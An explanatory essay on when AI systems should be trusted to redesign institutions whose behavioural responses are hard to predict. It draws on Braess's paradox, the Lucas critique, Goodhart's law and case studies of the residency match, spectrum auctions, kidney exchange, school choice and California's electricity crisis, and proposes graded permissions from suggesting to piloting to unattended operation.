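# When AI systems should be trusted to redesign institutions whose behaviour they cannot predict

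## What redesigning an institution means and why its effects are hard to predict

An institution is a set of rules that people act under, together with the behaviour that has grown up around those rules. At a doctor's surgery, for example, the written rule may be that the phone lines open at eight and callers get the day's appointments in order. Patients have learned to dial at 7:59, receptionists keep back a slot or two for a sick child, and people who cannot phone at eight go to the hospital instead. Redesigning an institution means changing its rules to get a better result. The designer writes the new rules, but everybody else determines the behavioural response, which is the change in what people do that the new rules cause.

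Market design is the branch of economics that builds and repairs the rules of particular markets and allocation systems. Algorithmic mechanism design studies such rules as algorithms and uses computers to search for new ones. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, says that learning AI systems have acted as designers of rules, as well as participants under them, since 2023. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on automating the design of voting rules. A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, write, program and act as an agent, will draft a tax schedule or a school timetable for anyone who asks.

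### Mechanisms and equilibria

A mechanism is a procedure that turns what participants report or bid into an outcome, and it is the part of an institution that a designer can specify completely. Suppose a family sells a piano by sealed bids. Each neighbour submits a price in an envelope, and the highest bidder gets the piano and pays what she bid. Novikov writes a mechanism as a pair ⟨M, g⟩, where M is the set of messages that participants may send and g is the function that maps those messages to an outcome. In the piano sale, M is the set of possible bids and g is the rule that the highest bidder wins and pays her bid, but neither determines what the neighbours will bid.

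To do that, a designer needs to predict how people will behave. The usual prediction is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing only their own action. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium, since any driver who switched sides alone would risk a crash. Driving on the right in France is one too. So the same situation can have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which of them people will reach. Novikov describes two ways of scoring a mechanism that can give different results in such cases. One uses the equilibrium that is best for the designer, and the other uses the worst. A designer who quotes only the best-case score is assuming that people will reach the best equilibrium.

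Some mechanisms remove much of the guesswork. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Change the piano sale so that the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A neighbour who values the piano at £300 now cannot do better than to write £300. If the best rival bid is £250, any bid above that wins the piano for £250, and a lower one throws away a gain of £50. If the best rival bid is £350, she can win only by paying £50 more than the piano is worth to her. Under the original rule she would have shaded her bid, by an amount that depended on her guesses about the neighbours. Formally, let *t* be what a participant truly wants, *r* any false report she might make and *s* the reports of everyone else. With *g* again as the function that turns reports into an outcome, and *V* as the value she puts on that outcome given her true wants,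 the requirement is

$$V_t\big(g(t,s)\big) \ge V_t\big(g(r,s)\big)$$

for every participant, every *t*, every *r* and every *s*. The inequality covers one person's lies inside the mechanism. It does not cover neighbours who meet the evening before and agree that only one of them will bid seriously.

### Three sizes of change

The surgery could adjust a number, say by lengthening appointments from ten minutes to twelve. Its records probably include appointments of different lengths, so it can extrapolate from them.

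An AI system could change the booking rule at a medical practice so that receptionists sort callers by need instead of by who rang first. Patients would then have a reason to describe their symptoms persuasively, rather than to dial at 7:59. Records from before the change would not show how patients describe their symptoms when an appointment depends on it.

The government could instead replace the whole system, ending registration with a local surgery and sending every patient through one national booking service. That would change many rules at once, along with the habits and acquaintances that the old rules supported. The state planning that the political scientist James Scott described replaced whole systems in this way, while the reforms of doctors' hiring and of spectrum auctions each replaced one rule.

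The size of a rule change is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. Adding one option can make everybody worse off.

### A forecast that holds behaviour fixed

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess published an example of a road network in which a new road slows every driver down. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel each morning from Start to End, either through town A or through town B. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 cars using it, and a wide stretch, which takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The narrow stretch comes first on the A route and last on the B route. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because some would switch if either were quicker. With 2,000 cars on each narrow stretch, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

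The city now builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A planner who assumes that traffic flows will stay the same forecasts a trip of 40 minutes, with 20 minutes to A, none on the link and 20 from B to End. The first driver to try the link gets almost exactly that. But a narrow stretch can never take more than 40 minutes, since there are only 4,000 cars, and a wide stretch always takes 45. Every driver therefore saves time by taking the narrow stretch at both ends of the trip, whatever the others do, so all 4,000 go through A, across the link and out through B. The trip now takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either of the old routes now takes 85 minutes. The planner forecast a saving of 25 minutes per trip, but each trip takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the link was built, which adds up to 1,000 hours of extra driving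 every morning.

Whether the link does harm depends on how many people drive. Braess's own example has six vehicles per unit of time and a trip cost that rises from 83 to 92. For that network, Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report that the harm appears only when demand lies between 2.58 and 8.89. Below that range the new road helps, and above it nobody uses it. The same calculation for the towns A and B gives these equilibrium trips, in minutes:

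| Drivers | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

A city that tested the link during a quiet holiday week, with 2,000 cars on the road, would see a 15-minute saving and keep the link.

Adding links to a network can leave real people worse off. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, paid participants to choose routes repeatedly in simulated networks, some with added links and some without. With experience, participants converged on the equilibrium routes in the enlarged network, even though their earnings fell sharply.

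The evidence from real cities is weaker. Stuttgart added a street to relieve its centre, but congestion got worse, and traffic improved after the authorities closed the street again. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the expected traffic jam did not happen. Seoul replaced a six-lane highway with a five-mile park, and Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reported that many transport professionals were surprised when traffic flow improved. Nagurney and Nagurney point out that demand is hard to control and travel times are hard to measure on real roads, and that many of these accounts come from the popular press. A closure may also lead some people not to drive at all. The cases show that professionals got the direction of an effect wrong, but not that Braess's mechanism was the reason.

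In Braess's network, anyone can calculate the 80-minute travel time by hand once the planner accounts for how drivers respond, and Nagurney and Nagurney show that suitable tolls would steer drivers back to the better pattern. This works because the planner knows how many drivers there are, what they want and how traffic affects travel time on every road. Designers of real institutions rarely have this kind of information, for several reasons.

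### Why the response is hard to forecast

The most natural way to learn how people respond is to look at how they responded before. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained what is wrong with that. Lucas wrote the standard forecasting model of the time as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they put a new *x* into the formula and keep the old θ. But θ summarises how people make decisions, and people decide partly on what they expect policy to be. A new policy, once people understand it, changes θ. This is the Lucas critique: relations that an economist estimates under old rules change under new ones.

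Lucas's case was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such measures as though every tax change were permanent. But a government fighting a recession offers the credit for a short time, so that firms will buy sooner. A temporary credit gives firms a far stronger reason to buy now, because a year later they will own a discounted machine that their rivals must buy at full price. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, with gaps averaging five years, would have about 4.5 times the forecast effect. In the extreme case, the ratio of the actual effect to the forecast is (2 + 0.14 − 0.15)/(0.14 + 0.15), or about 7. Lucas offered these figures as orders of magnitude and conceded that more realistic delays in investment would probably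 reduce them somewhat.

Lucas granted that the old models forecast well from one quarter to the next, but denied that this was any evidence about the effects of a change in policy. Likewise, an AI system that has learned from decades of records may predict accurately under the present rules and still predict badly under the rules it proposes. Lucas thought good estimates were possible for rules that are stable and that everyone understands, because an analyst can then work out what people will expect. He did not think they were possible for one-off measures or for policies that depend on fooling people.

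People respond to measurements as well as to policies. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. England's ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of possibly life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and health managers whose organisations missed key targets could lose their jobs. According to the London School of Economics, research by its professor Gwyn Bevan showed that such strong incentives improve reported performance and also lead to gaming. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* also reports that less urgent patients, who had no target, sometimes waited several hours.

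Targets can work despite Goodhart's law. By 2002 hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales, which had broadly similar funding and goals but did not publicly rank its hospitals. The problem grows as people optimise harder for a metric. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say the failure occurs when people have used a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful, and they distinguish several ways this can happen. An AI system that searches through millions of possible rules for the highest score optimises its metric harder than any committee could. Pournaras and colleagues add that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise for in a society.

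The effects of a redesign also depend on the faults it leaves in place. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory of second best in 1956, which holds that if one condition for an ideal outcome fails and can't be restored, meeting more of the other conditions may make matters worse. Suppose a town has a single cement maker. The price buyers will pay starts at £100 a tonne and falls steadily by £1 for each tonne sold. Each tonne costs £20 to produce, and its dust does £40 of damage to people living downwind. That damage is a spillover, an effect on people who are not party to the purchase. The monopolist keeps the price at £60 by selling only 40 tonnes. A reformer then breaks up the firm to create competition, and the price falls to £20 and sales double to 80 tonnes. But a tonne's true cost, including the dust, is £60, and the extra 40 tonnes are worth less than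 that to their buyers. The first 40 tonnes produced a net benefit of £800, and the next 40 produce a net loss of the same size. The reform would have been harmless if there had been a tax on dust. Without one, the monopoly's high price happened to limit the damage as a tax would have, and an adviser who compared the cement market with a textbook would have had no way of noticing this.

Some of what a designer needs to know is not recorded anywhere. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much economic knowledge consists of temporary local facts known only to the people on the spot. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. Annual tonnage figures do not show which ship has room this week, so a planner who used them to reassign cargo could eliminate the shipper's trade without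 knowing it existed. Computers now collect far more local detail than anyone could in 1945, which weakens Hayek's argument but does not defeat it. People look for half-empty ships only when finding one is profitable, so a change in the rules can stop anyone from acquiring the knowledge. Those who already have it may keep quiet if reporting it honestly would put them at a disadvantage. A strategy-proof mechanism helps with this second problem, but only for information the designer thought to ask for.

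### Risk and uncertainty

Some of this ignorance is manageable. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A life insurer does not know which customers will die this year but knows fairly well how many will, and the number of cars on Braess's roads tomorrow is a similar case. Under uncertainty, people do not know all the possible outcomes. For example, an ambulance manager may meet the eight-minute target with a trick that no manager has yet thought of. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921, between chances that people can measure and chances that they cannot. Unknown outcomes are the hardest case, because people cannot assign a probability to something they have not thought of.

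Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper on AI regulation, argues that regulators routinely mistake one for the other. Laws that sort AI systems into risk classes presuppose that somebody can list the harms beforehand. Firms then split up or rebrand their products to stay below a threshold, and the harm moves to places where fewer people are watching. Paz argues from the general theory of complex systems and does not measure how often this happens. The examples above also do not fully support the paper's stronger claim, that better risk models cannot solve the problem. Economists could roughly estimate the response to Lucas's tax credit once somebody thought of modelling it. But no model can guarantee that somebody has thought of everything, and the only remedy for that is to let people act under the new rules, a few at first, and watch what happens.

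### Trust as a ladder of permissions

For an official, trusting a proposal means permitting something. The permissions come in levels, and each level lets the proposal affect people's lives more than the one below.

| Permission | What it allows | The link between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| To suggest | Officials read the proposal; no rule changes | The link is a line on a map |
| To test | Analysts try the design in simulation, in a backtest (a check of a model against past events that its builders did not use) or with paid participants | Volunteers choose routes on a screen |
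| To pilot | A real but limited group lives under the new rule, so that officials can learn whether to extend it | The city opens the link for a few ordinary working weeks |
| To extend | The rule spreads in steps, and at each step officials decide whether to continue, stop or reverse | The city keeps the link and builds others, timing trips after each one |
| To run unattended | The AI system operates and adjusts the rule, and no person approves each change | Software opens and closes links by itself |

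A mistaken suggestion from an AI system wastes an official's afternoon, but a mistake in a rule that runs unattended can affect everyone under it before anybody notices, and by then people may have moved house, signed contracts or closed a business because of it. An AI system may also deserve different permissions for different jobs. Permission to adjust a city's tolls within a narrow band, for example, does not justify letting it redesign the road network. An official considering an AI system's proposal therefore has to decide which permissions to grant, and on what evidence, when neither of them can list everything that people may do in response.

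## Redesigns that worked: doctors, spectrum, kidneys and schools

Economists have redesigned how hospitals hire junior doctors, how governments sell radio frequencies, how strangers exchange kidneys and how cities assign children to schools. People made these designs, using computers for the calculations, so the cases show what it took to earn trust before AI systems started proposing designs.

The economist Alvin Roth worked on the redesigns for doctors, kidneys and schools, but not on the sale of spectrum. In *What Have We Learned from Market Design?*, Roth (2009) argues that a market needs thickness, meaning that enough people come ready to deal at the same time. It must also overcome congestion, which occurs when people have more offers than they have time to consider. Finally, it must be safe, so that nobody does better by dealing outside it or misstating what they want.

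### Doctors and hospitals

American medical graduates start work in a residency, a hospital job that is also part of their training. Hospitals used to compete for residents by hiring earlier than their rivals, and by 1945 some students were accepting jobs almost two years before they graduated. The medical schools then agreed to release no information about students before a set date. That controlled the early hiring, but a student might take days to turn down an offer, and by then the hospital's next choices had often accepted other jobs, so hospitals began to demand immediate answers. In the early 1950s the medical associations set up a clearing house, today's National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Students and hospital programmes interview each other and submit ranked lists, which the clearing house uses to match students to programmes.

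The procedure behind it is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied formally in 1962. Suppose that three doctors and three hospitals, with one post each, submit these lists:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Lakeside | Mercy |
| Ben | City | Mercy | Lakeside |
| Chloe | Mercy | Lakeside | City |
| City | Chloe | Ana | Ben |
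| Lakeside | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Mercy | Ben | Chloe | Ana |

Each doctor applies to their first choice. Ana and Ben both apply to City, which holds Ana's application and rejects Ben. Chloe applies to Mercy, which holds hers. Ben now tries Mercy, which prefers him and drops Chloe. She applies to Lakeside, which has nobody, and the procedure stops with Ana at City, Ben at Mercy and Chloe at Lakeside. Acceptance is "deferred" because Mercy was only holding Chloe's application and could still take Ben instead.

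The result is stable, meaning no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than the matches they got. Ben would prefer City, for instance, but City prefers Ana. An unstable result would give some doctor and hospital a reason to make a private deal, and enough of these deals would bring back the early hiring.

If the hospitals make the offers instead, City picks Chloe, Lakeside picks Ana and Mercy picks Ben. Each doctor has one offer and accepts it. This matching is stable too, but every hospital gets its first choice, while Ana drops to her second and Chloe to her third. Ana could do better by lying. If she lists only City, she rejects Lakeside, which then makes Chloe an offer. Chloe gives up City for Lakeside, and City turns to Ana. When doctors propose, no doctor can gain by lying, although a hospital with several posts sometimes can.

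All this assumes that each doctor chooses a job independently of the others. That did little harm in the 1950s, when nearly all medical students were men, but later more graduates were married to each other and wanted two jobs in the same area. Suppose that Lakeside closes, and that Ana and Ben marry and will accept only one pair of jobs, Ana at City and Ben at Mercy. Everyone else's list stays as it is in the table. If the couple take their two jobs, City would rather have Chloe, who is free. If Chloe replaces Ana at City, Ben gives up his job at Mercy. Chloe then moves to Mercy, her first choice, which leaves City empty. The couple can now take both jobs again, because Mercy prefers Ben to Chloe. Every arrangement gives somebody a reason to break it, so no stable matching exists.

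By the mid-1990s students had another complaint, that the NRMP's algorithm relied mostly on offers from hospitals. Student groups and Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen wanted it changed. In 1995 the NRMP's board brought in Roth, who proposed a study in three phases. He would first build an algorithm in which students propose and compare it with the old one, then examine how students and hospitals behave, including at the interview stage, and finally test how the results would change with the numbers of jobs and applicants. The board went ahead with the comparison of algorithms.

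Theory showed what could go wrong with couples but not how often. To find out, Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, ran both algorithms on the lists people had submitted in five past years. Their new algorithm adds applicants one at a time. Each newcomer applies down her list, and anyone she displaces applies again. When a couple's move leaves a post empty, the algorithm goes back to the applicants who would prefer that post. This process can loop, as it does with Ana, Ben and Chloe. On the real lists it looped least when couples entered after everybody else, so the designers fixed that order. Every version they tried found a stable matching each time.

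| Year | Applicants | Match changed | Better under the new algorithm | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

The switch would have changed the match of 91 applicants out of about 111,000, or fewer than one in a thousand. Of these, 26 would have done worse. In a market without couples or other linked jobs, none would have, so this number measures how far the real market departs from the simple theory.

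The numbers are small because interviews are expensive. A student ranks only the programmes that interviewed her, and when those are few, stable matchings can hardly differ from one another and there is little opportunity for gaming. Roth and Peranson warned that small numbers can still matter, though. An applicant may care a great deal about going to Miami instead of Seattle, while a hospital may see little difference between its seventh and seventeenth candidates. That argument helped persuade the board, which adopted the new algorithm in May 1997 and first used it in March 1998.

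The doctor match still works. The NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026) reports that hospitals offered 44,344 posts and filled 93.5 per cent of them before the follow-up round for leftover places. The match rate for the 1,258 couples was 93.0 per cent. Stability may still keep some couples apart. *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?* (2025) reports that, in a synthetic match with 1,000 couples, deferred acceptance put 54.9 per cent of them in the same location. A matching with 10 per cent of blocking pairs (doctors and hospitals with a reason to deal privately) raised this to 67 per cent.

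The problems now arise before the algorithm runs. Electronic forms made it easy to apply to dozens of programmes, and Roth (2026) describes the congestion in applications and interviews that followed in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*. One doctor, who is suing over the fees, paid $1,691 to send 81 applications. Remedies proposed in *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025) include capping applications or interviews and letting applicants signal which programmes they most want. The surge in interviews also matters for the 1990s experiments, because Roth and Peranson's reassuring result holds only while each applicant interviews at few places. The old lists could not show how many interviews applicants would do once applying became easy.

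The match's effect on pay is also disputed. The House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a staff report, argues that the match frees hospitals from competing on pay, and that Congress should consider repealing the antitrust exemption it granted in 2004. Residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, and more than 95 per cent of hospitals start all their residents on the same salary. The NRMP (2025) had already responded to the committee's inquiry by blaming federal funding rules and a nearly fixed supply of posts with too many applicants. In earlier work with the economist Muriel Niederle, Roth found that specialties with and without a match pay the same. But if a hospital has one pay scale for all residents, a match that lowered pay would lower it in every specialty, so equal pay doesn't show that the match has no effect. The experiments of the 1990s didn't test this because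 they took pay as given.

### Radio spectrum

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to award licences for radio frequencies after hearings at which lawyers argued for the applicants. By 1982 applications for mobile phone licences had overwhelmed that process, and Congress allowed lotteries. Winners could resell their licences, so speculators applied in huge numbers. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, describes how phone companies then had to buy up small licences from the speculators, which delayed nationwide service.

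New Zealand began selling spectrum earlier, under a 1989 law. It used the same strategy-proof rule as the piano sale, under which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. One bidder offered NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. Another offered NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. McAfee, in *Auction Design for the Real World*, blames the lack of a reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept. The rule gave bidders no reason to shade their bids, but the price was still low when there was no serious second bidder. The loss may have been smaller than these examples suggest. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that the country's cellular licences fetched prices very similar to American ones after adjusting for differences in population. Australia made a different mistake by letting winners withdraw without a penalty. In one sale there, the price fell from A$212 million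 to A$117 million after withdrawals.

In 1993 Congress told the FCC to start auctions by July 1994. Evan Kwerel, an economist at the agency, published a draft, and telephone companies with no experience of auctions hired academics to respond to it. Kwerel came to favour a design by Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. All the licences are on sale at once, in rounds. After each round the FCC posts the highest bid on every licence, and a new bid must beat it by a set step, such as 5 or 10 per cent. A company outbid on one licence can therefore switch to a similar, cheaper one. Under an activity rule, a company that has been bidding for ten licences cannot start bidding for an eleventh late in the auction, which stops bidders from waiting to see what everyone else does. A bidder who withdraws pays the difference if the licence then sells for less, which would have made the Australian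 withdrawals expensive.

Researchers tested the rules on paid bidders in a laboratory before the FCC ran its first auction in 1994. Similar licences sold for similar prices, which had not happened under most older designs. By the end of 2001, auctions based on this design had raised more than $100 billion worldwide. Milgrom co-invented the design and so is not a neutral source, but the revenue is public record. Congress's main aim, however, was efficient use of the spectrum, which revenue does not measure.

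The hardest test came in 2016 and 2017, when the FCC set out to move frequencies from television stations to mobile carriers. Epstein (2017), the official in charge, explains in *Remarks of Gary M Epstein* that nobody knew how much spectrum the stations would sell, where, or at what price. The FCC linked two auctions. In one, it offered the stations falling prices until they accepted or dropped out. In the other, carriers bid against each other for what the stations would give up. If the carriers' money did not cover the stations' payments and the cost of moving the remaining channels, the FCC could try again with less spectrum.

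That provision mattered because carriers left 42 megahertz unbought that stations had been willing to sell, according to a complaint from the broadcasters' side in TVNewsCheck's *Incentive Auction Ending At $18 Billion* (2017). The auction still cleared 84 megahertz and raised $19.8 billion, of which more than $10 billion went to 175 stations. Another 957 stations had to change channel, whereas early industry estimates had put the number affected at about 1,300. The FCC scheduled the moves in ten phases over 39 months. The work had taken five years and occupied more than 100 staff at any given time. Even a working design needs continued political support. Congress let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and did not restore it until July 2025.

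### Kidneys

A healthy person can donate a kidney, but the patient they want to help may have the wrong blood type or antibodies against the donor's tissue. Two such pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Before December 2004, the 14 transplant centres of New England had carried out a total of five exchanges. Hospitals sent incompatible donors home, often without keeping a record, so nobody had a pool of pairs to search for swaps.

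Roth and the economists Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a shared database, with exchanges among any number of pairs, and sent their paper to kidney surgeons. The design changed after one of the surgeons, Frank Delmonico, met them for lunch. Surgeons do all the operations in an exchange at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney might back out. Two pairs therefore need four operating rooms and four teams, and three pairs need six of each. Because of this, the economists worked out how to run exchanges between two pairs only. The New England programme started with those and kept count of the three-way exchanges it was missing. Further analysis showed that three-way exchanges would add many transplants and that larger ones would add few, once the pool was big enough. The programme then took steps to accommodate three-way exchanges.

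Some planned exchanges fell through. A patient's antibodies change over time, so a pair who match in the database may fail the final test. That test could take weeks, and in the meantime other exchanges used donors whom the programme could have reassigned if the result had come sooner. Roth does not say how often this happened.

Chains solved part of the problem with operating rooms by letting surgeons operate in stages. A chain starts with someone who offers a kidney to anyone who needs it. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, and the patient's partner can give to the patient in the next pair later. If the partner backs out, the next pair loses the transplant it was expecting but still has its own donor's kidney to trade. In an ordinary swap done in stages, the disappointed pair would already have given a kidney away. The Alliance for Paired Donation began the first chain of this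 kind in July 2007, and four patients had received kidneys by the time Roth described it.

As more hospitals joined, reporting every pair to the central exchange became risky for them. Suppose a hospital has two pairs who could swap with each other. If it reports them, the exchange may match each with a pair elsewhere, giving four transplants instead of two. But it may match one of them with a child at another hospital and leave the other without a transplant. A hospital that fears this does the swap itself and sends the exchange only the pairs that are hard to match. Roth's remedy was to guarantee a transplant to any pair that could have swapped in-house, but surgeons disliked putting those pairs ahead of the child.

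Regional pools were also too small for patients with many antibodies, and Congress passed a law to clear a possible legal obstacle to national exchange. Ostrovsky and Pathak (2024), in *Working Group Report*, put the total at over 1,000 exchange transplants a year, more than a hundred times the earlier figure. Exchange has eased the shortage, but more than 90,000 Americans are still waiting for a kidney.

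### Schools

New York City assigns more than 90,000 students a year to over 500 high school programmes. Until 2003, each student listed up to five programmes, schools chose among their applicants, and the city sent out offers by letter in three rounds. About 50,000 students got an offer in the first round, and 17,000 of those got more than one, which blocked places for others. About 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. Schools made things worse by hiding places from the city to fill later with students who were unhappy with their offers.

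The city switched to deferred acceptance for the students who entered in 2004, and the number it had to assign by hand dropped to about 3,000 a year, many of whom had not sent in a list. Over the next three years, schools learned that they no longer gained by hiding places, and they disclosed more of them. This change in behaviour helped the reform, and more students got their first or second choice each year even though the algorithm stayed the same.

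Boston already had a central procedure for assigning children to schools, but parents could hurt their child's chances by ranking schools honestly. The procedure permanently assigned as many children as possible to their first choices before considering any second choices. If the hospitals in the earlier table were schools and their lists were priorities, City would admit Ana and Mercy would admit Chloe. Ben would then find Mercy full, although he had priority over Chloe there, and would end up at Lakeside, his last choice. He would have got into Mercy if he had ranked it first. Some Boston families studied school capacities and sibling numbers to avoid this problem, while others did not know about it. In 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategy-proof algorithm because it "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well, and the city adopted one.

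The new algorithm did not make every part of the policy work. Boston gave neighbourhood children priority for half of the seats at each school, but Ostrovsky and Pathak report research showing that this had almost the same effect as no priority at all, because of the order in which the computer filled the seats. Suppose a school has 100 seats, and a lottery ranks 100 applicants from the neighbourhood and 100 from elsewhere. The computer first gives the 50 reserved seats to the neighbours with the best lottery numbers. The remaining neighbours all have poor numbers, so outsiders win the 50 open seats, and the school ends up half and half, as it would under a plain lottery. If the computer had filled the open seats first, neighbours would have won about 25 of those and then all 50 reserved seats, or about 75 in total. Parents could report their choices truthfully under either order, so checking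 that the algorithm was strategy-proof would not have revealed the error. Changing the order also cannot create more seats at the schools that parents want.

### What the cases have in common

Each redesign replaced one procedure and left the rest of the institution alone. The residency algorithm assigns doctors to hospitals, but the hospitals still set hours and pay. This narrow scope made the change possible to test. It also explains why the algorithm can succeed while residents have good reason to complain about other parts of their jobs. Sönmez and Ünver have since argued for such limited redesigns as a general policy.

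The designers could also specify exactly what information they needed, which was a ranked list, a bid or a blood test. Hayek's shipper could not have put his knowledge into such a form. The designers were also repairing a failure that people had already counted. When 30,000 children a year go to schools they did not choose, officials can tell within a year whether a new procedure does better, and even a moderately bad one would be an improvement. The match runs every March, so its operators also learn quickly whether a change has worked. But congestion in interviews built up over many years, and no single year's results would have exposed it.

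Still, the first design was seldom the final one. The economists' original kidney proposal allowed exchanges too large for any hospital to carry out, which they learned from a surgeon who came to lunch. An AI system working from the medical data alone could easily make the same proposal. Roth was studying the residency match in the early 1980s and is still writing about its faults in 2026. An official who adopts an AI system's design should ask who will still be accountable for it in ten years.

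### Failures in the record

A sceptic can fairly object that people write up the redesigns that succeed, and that these accounts come largely from the designers. Roth, Milgrom and Epstein were all describing their own work, and the NRMP was defending its own match.

The literature also includes failures, however. Roth (2018) argues in *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design* that the clearest lessons sometimes come from marketplaces that fail. Some of these failures provide the best evidence that stability matters. In the 1960s a Royal Commission recommended American-style clearing houses for junior doctors in Britain. The American medical journals had not explained the algorithm in detail, so each region of the National Health Service invented its own. Most regions whose algorithms produced unstable matchings abandoned them, while the stable algorithms survived. Because regions also differ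 in other ways, Roth and the economist John Kagel compared Edinburgh's stable procedure with Newcastle's unstable one in a laboratory, keeping everything else the same. The difference in procedure was enough to reproduce Edinburgh's success and Newcastle's failure. Nobody had picked these regions to make a good story, so they are a better answer to the sceptic than any of the four successes.

A stable procedure can also fail. American gastroenterologists used one from 1986 until the late 1990s, but abandoned it after an unexpected shock in 1996 to the supply of and demand for posts. Hospitals gradually returned to hiring almost two years ahead, and increasingly recruited their own residents. When the profession wanted to restart the match, programme directors feared that rivals would make early offers while they waited for it. Roth and colleagues recommended a rule modelled on graduate school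 admissions, where a student who accepts an early offer may still withdraw before a common deadline. Such a rule makes early offers much less useful to hospitals and waiting safer for everyone. Nobody has a list of all attempted redesigns, however, so officials cannot use these cases to estimate how often a careful one fails.

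## Redesigns that failed: electricity, buses, farms and privatisation

The gastroenterologists' failed match inconvenienced one profession. California's electricity markets, Santiago's buses, Tanzania's planned villages and Russia's privatisation harmed millions of people.

### California's electricity markets

Until the 1990s, three private utilities generated most of California's power, carried it to customers and charged regulated prices. After a 1996 law broke up this arrangement, the utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations and had to buy electricity through a new Power Exchange, which auctioned power for each hour of the next day. A separate organisation, the Independent System Operator, ran the grid, bought reserves, corrected last-minute imbalances and charged traders for using crowded lines. Sellers could move between these markets, so a rule in one affected supply in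 the others. Rilinger (2021), in *The Organizational Roots of Market Design Failure*, counts about a dozen linked markets and says that no computer of the time could have worked through what people might do in them.

California's lawmakers expected competition to make wholesale power cheap. They cut household rates by 10 per cent and froze them, and the utilities planned to pay off old investments with the gap between the frozen rate and the low wholesale price. The markets opened in 1998, and the plan worked for two years. Wholesale prices began to jump in spring 2000, and by December they were more than ten times as high as a year earlier. The utilities had to buy at those prices and resell at the frozen rate. The largest, Pacific Gas & Electric, went bankrupt in April 2001, and the grid operator cut power to parts of the state in rotation on several days that winter and spring. Christopher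 Weare of the Public Policy Institute of California put the total cost at $40 billion to $45 billion.

Electricity is unusually easy to overcharge for because nobody could store much of it and a new power station takes more than a year to connect. Suppose ten companies can each generate 1,000 megawatts. When customers want 8,500 megawatts, any nine companies can supply them, so a company that asks too much sells nothing. When customers want 9,500, nine companies fall 500 short. Each company then knows that the grid must buy from it at whatever price it names, and customers on frozen rates have no reason to use less. The usual index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, is 1,000 in both cases, so a regulator who relied on it would miss the companies' power to overcharge when demand is high.

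Traders could also make money without any such power. Enron's lawyers described one scheme, which the traders called Death Star, in a memo of December 2000. It worked like this, with invented prices:

1. Too many traders want to send power south through California, so the grid operator pays $30 a megawatt-hour to anyone who books a delivery north, since the two flows cancel out.
2. Enron books 100 megawatts north, from Lake Mead in Nevada to the Oregon border, and collects $3,000 an hour.
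3. Enron books the same 100 megawatts back to Lake Mead on lines outside the operator's territory, for $1,000 an hour.
4. The power ends where it began, so no generator runs and no line gets any emptier. Enron keeps $2,000 an hour.

The operator could see only the half of the loop that crossed its own grid.

A market like this needs somebody who can freeze prices or take back excess profits at short notice. Rilinger finds that the designers understood why this was needed, and that some had published papers on how sellers gain market power on a grid. Yet they told regulators that temporary data collection would be enough. California ended up with four small monitoring units that could not see all the data or punish anyone. The head of one unit recalled that monitoring was "sort of an afterthought".

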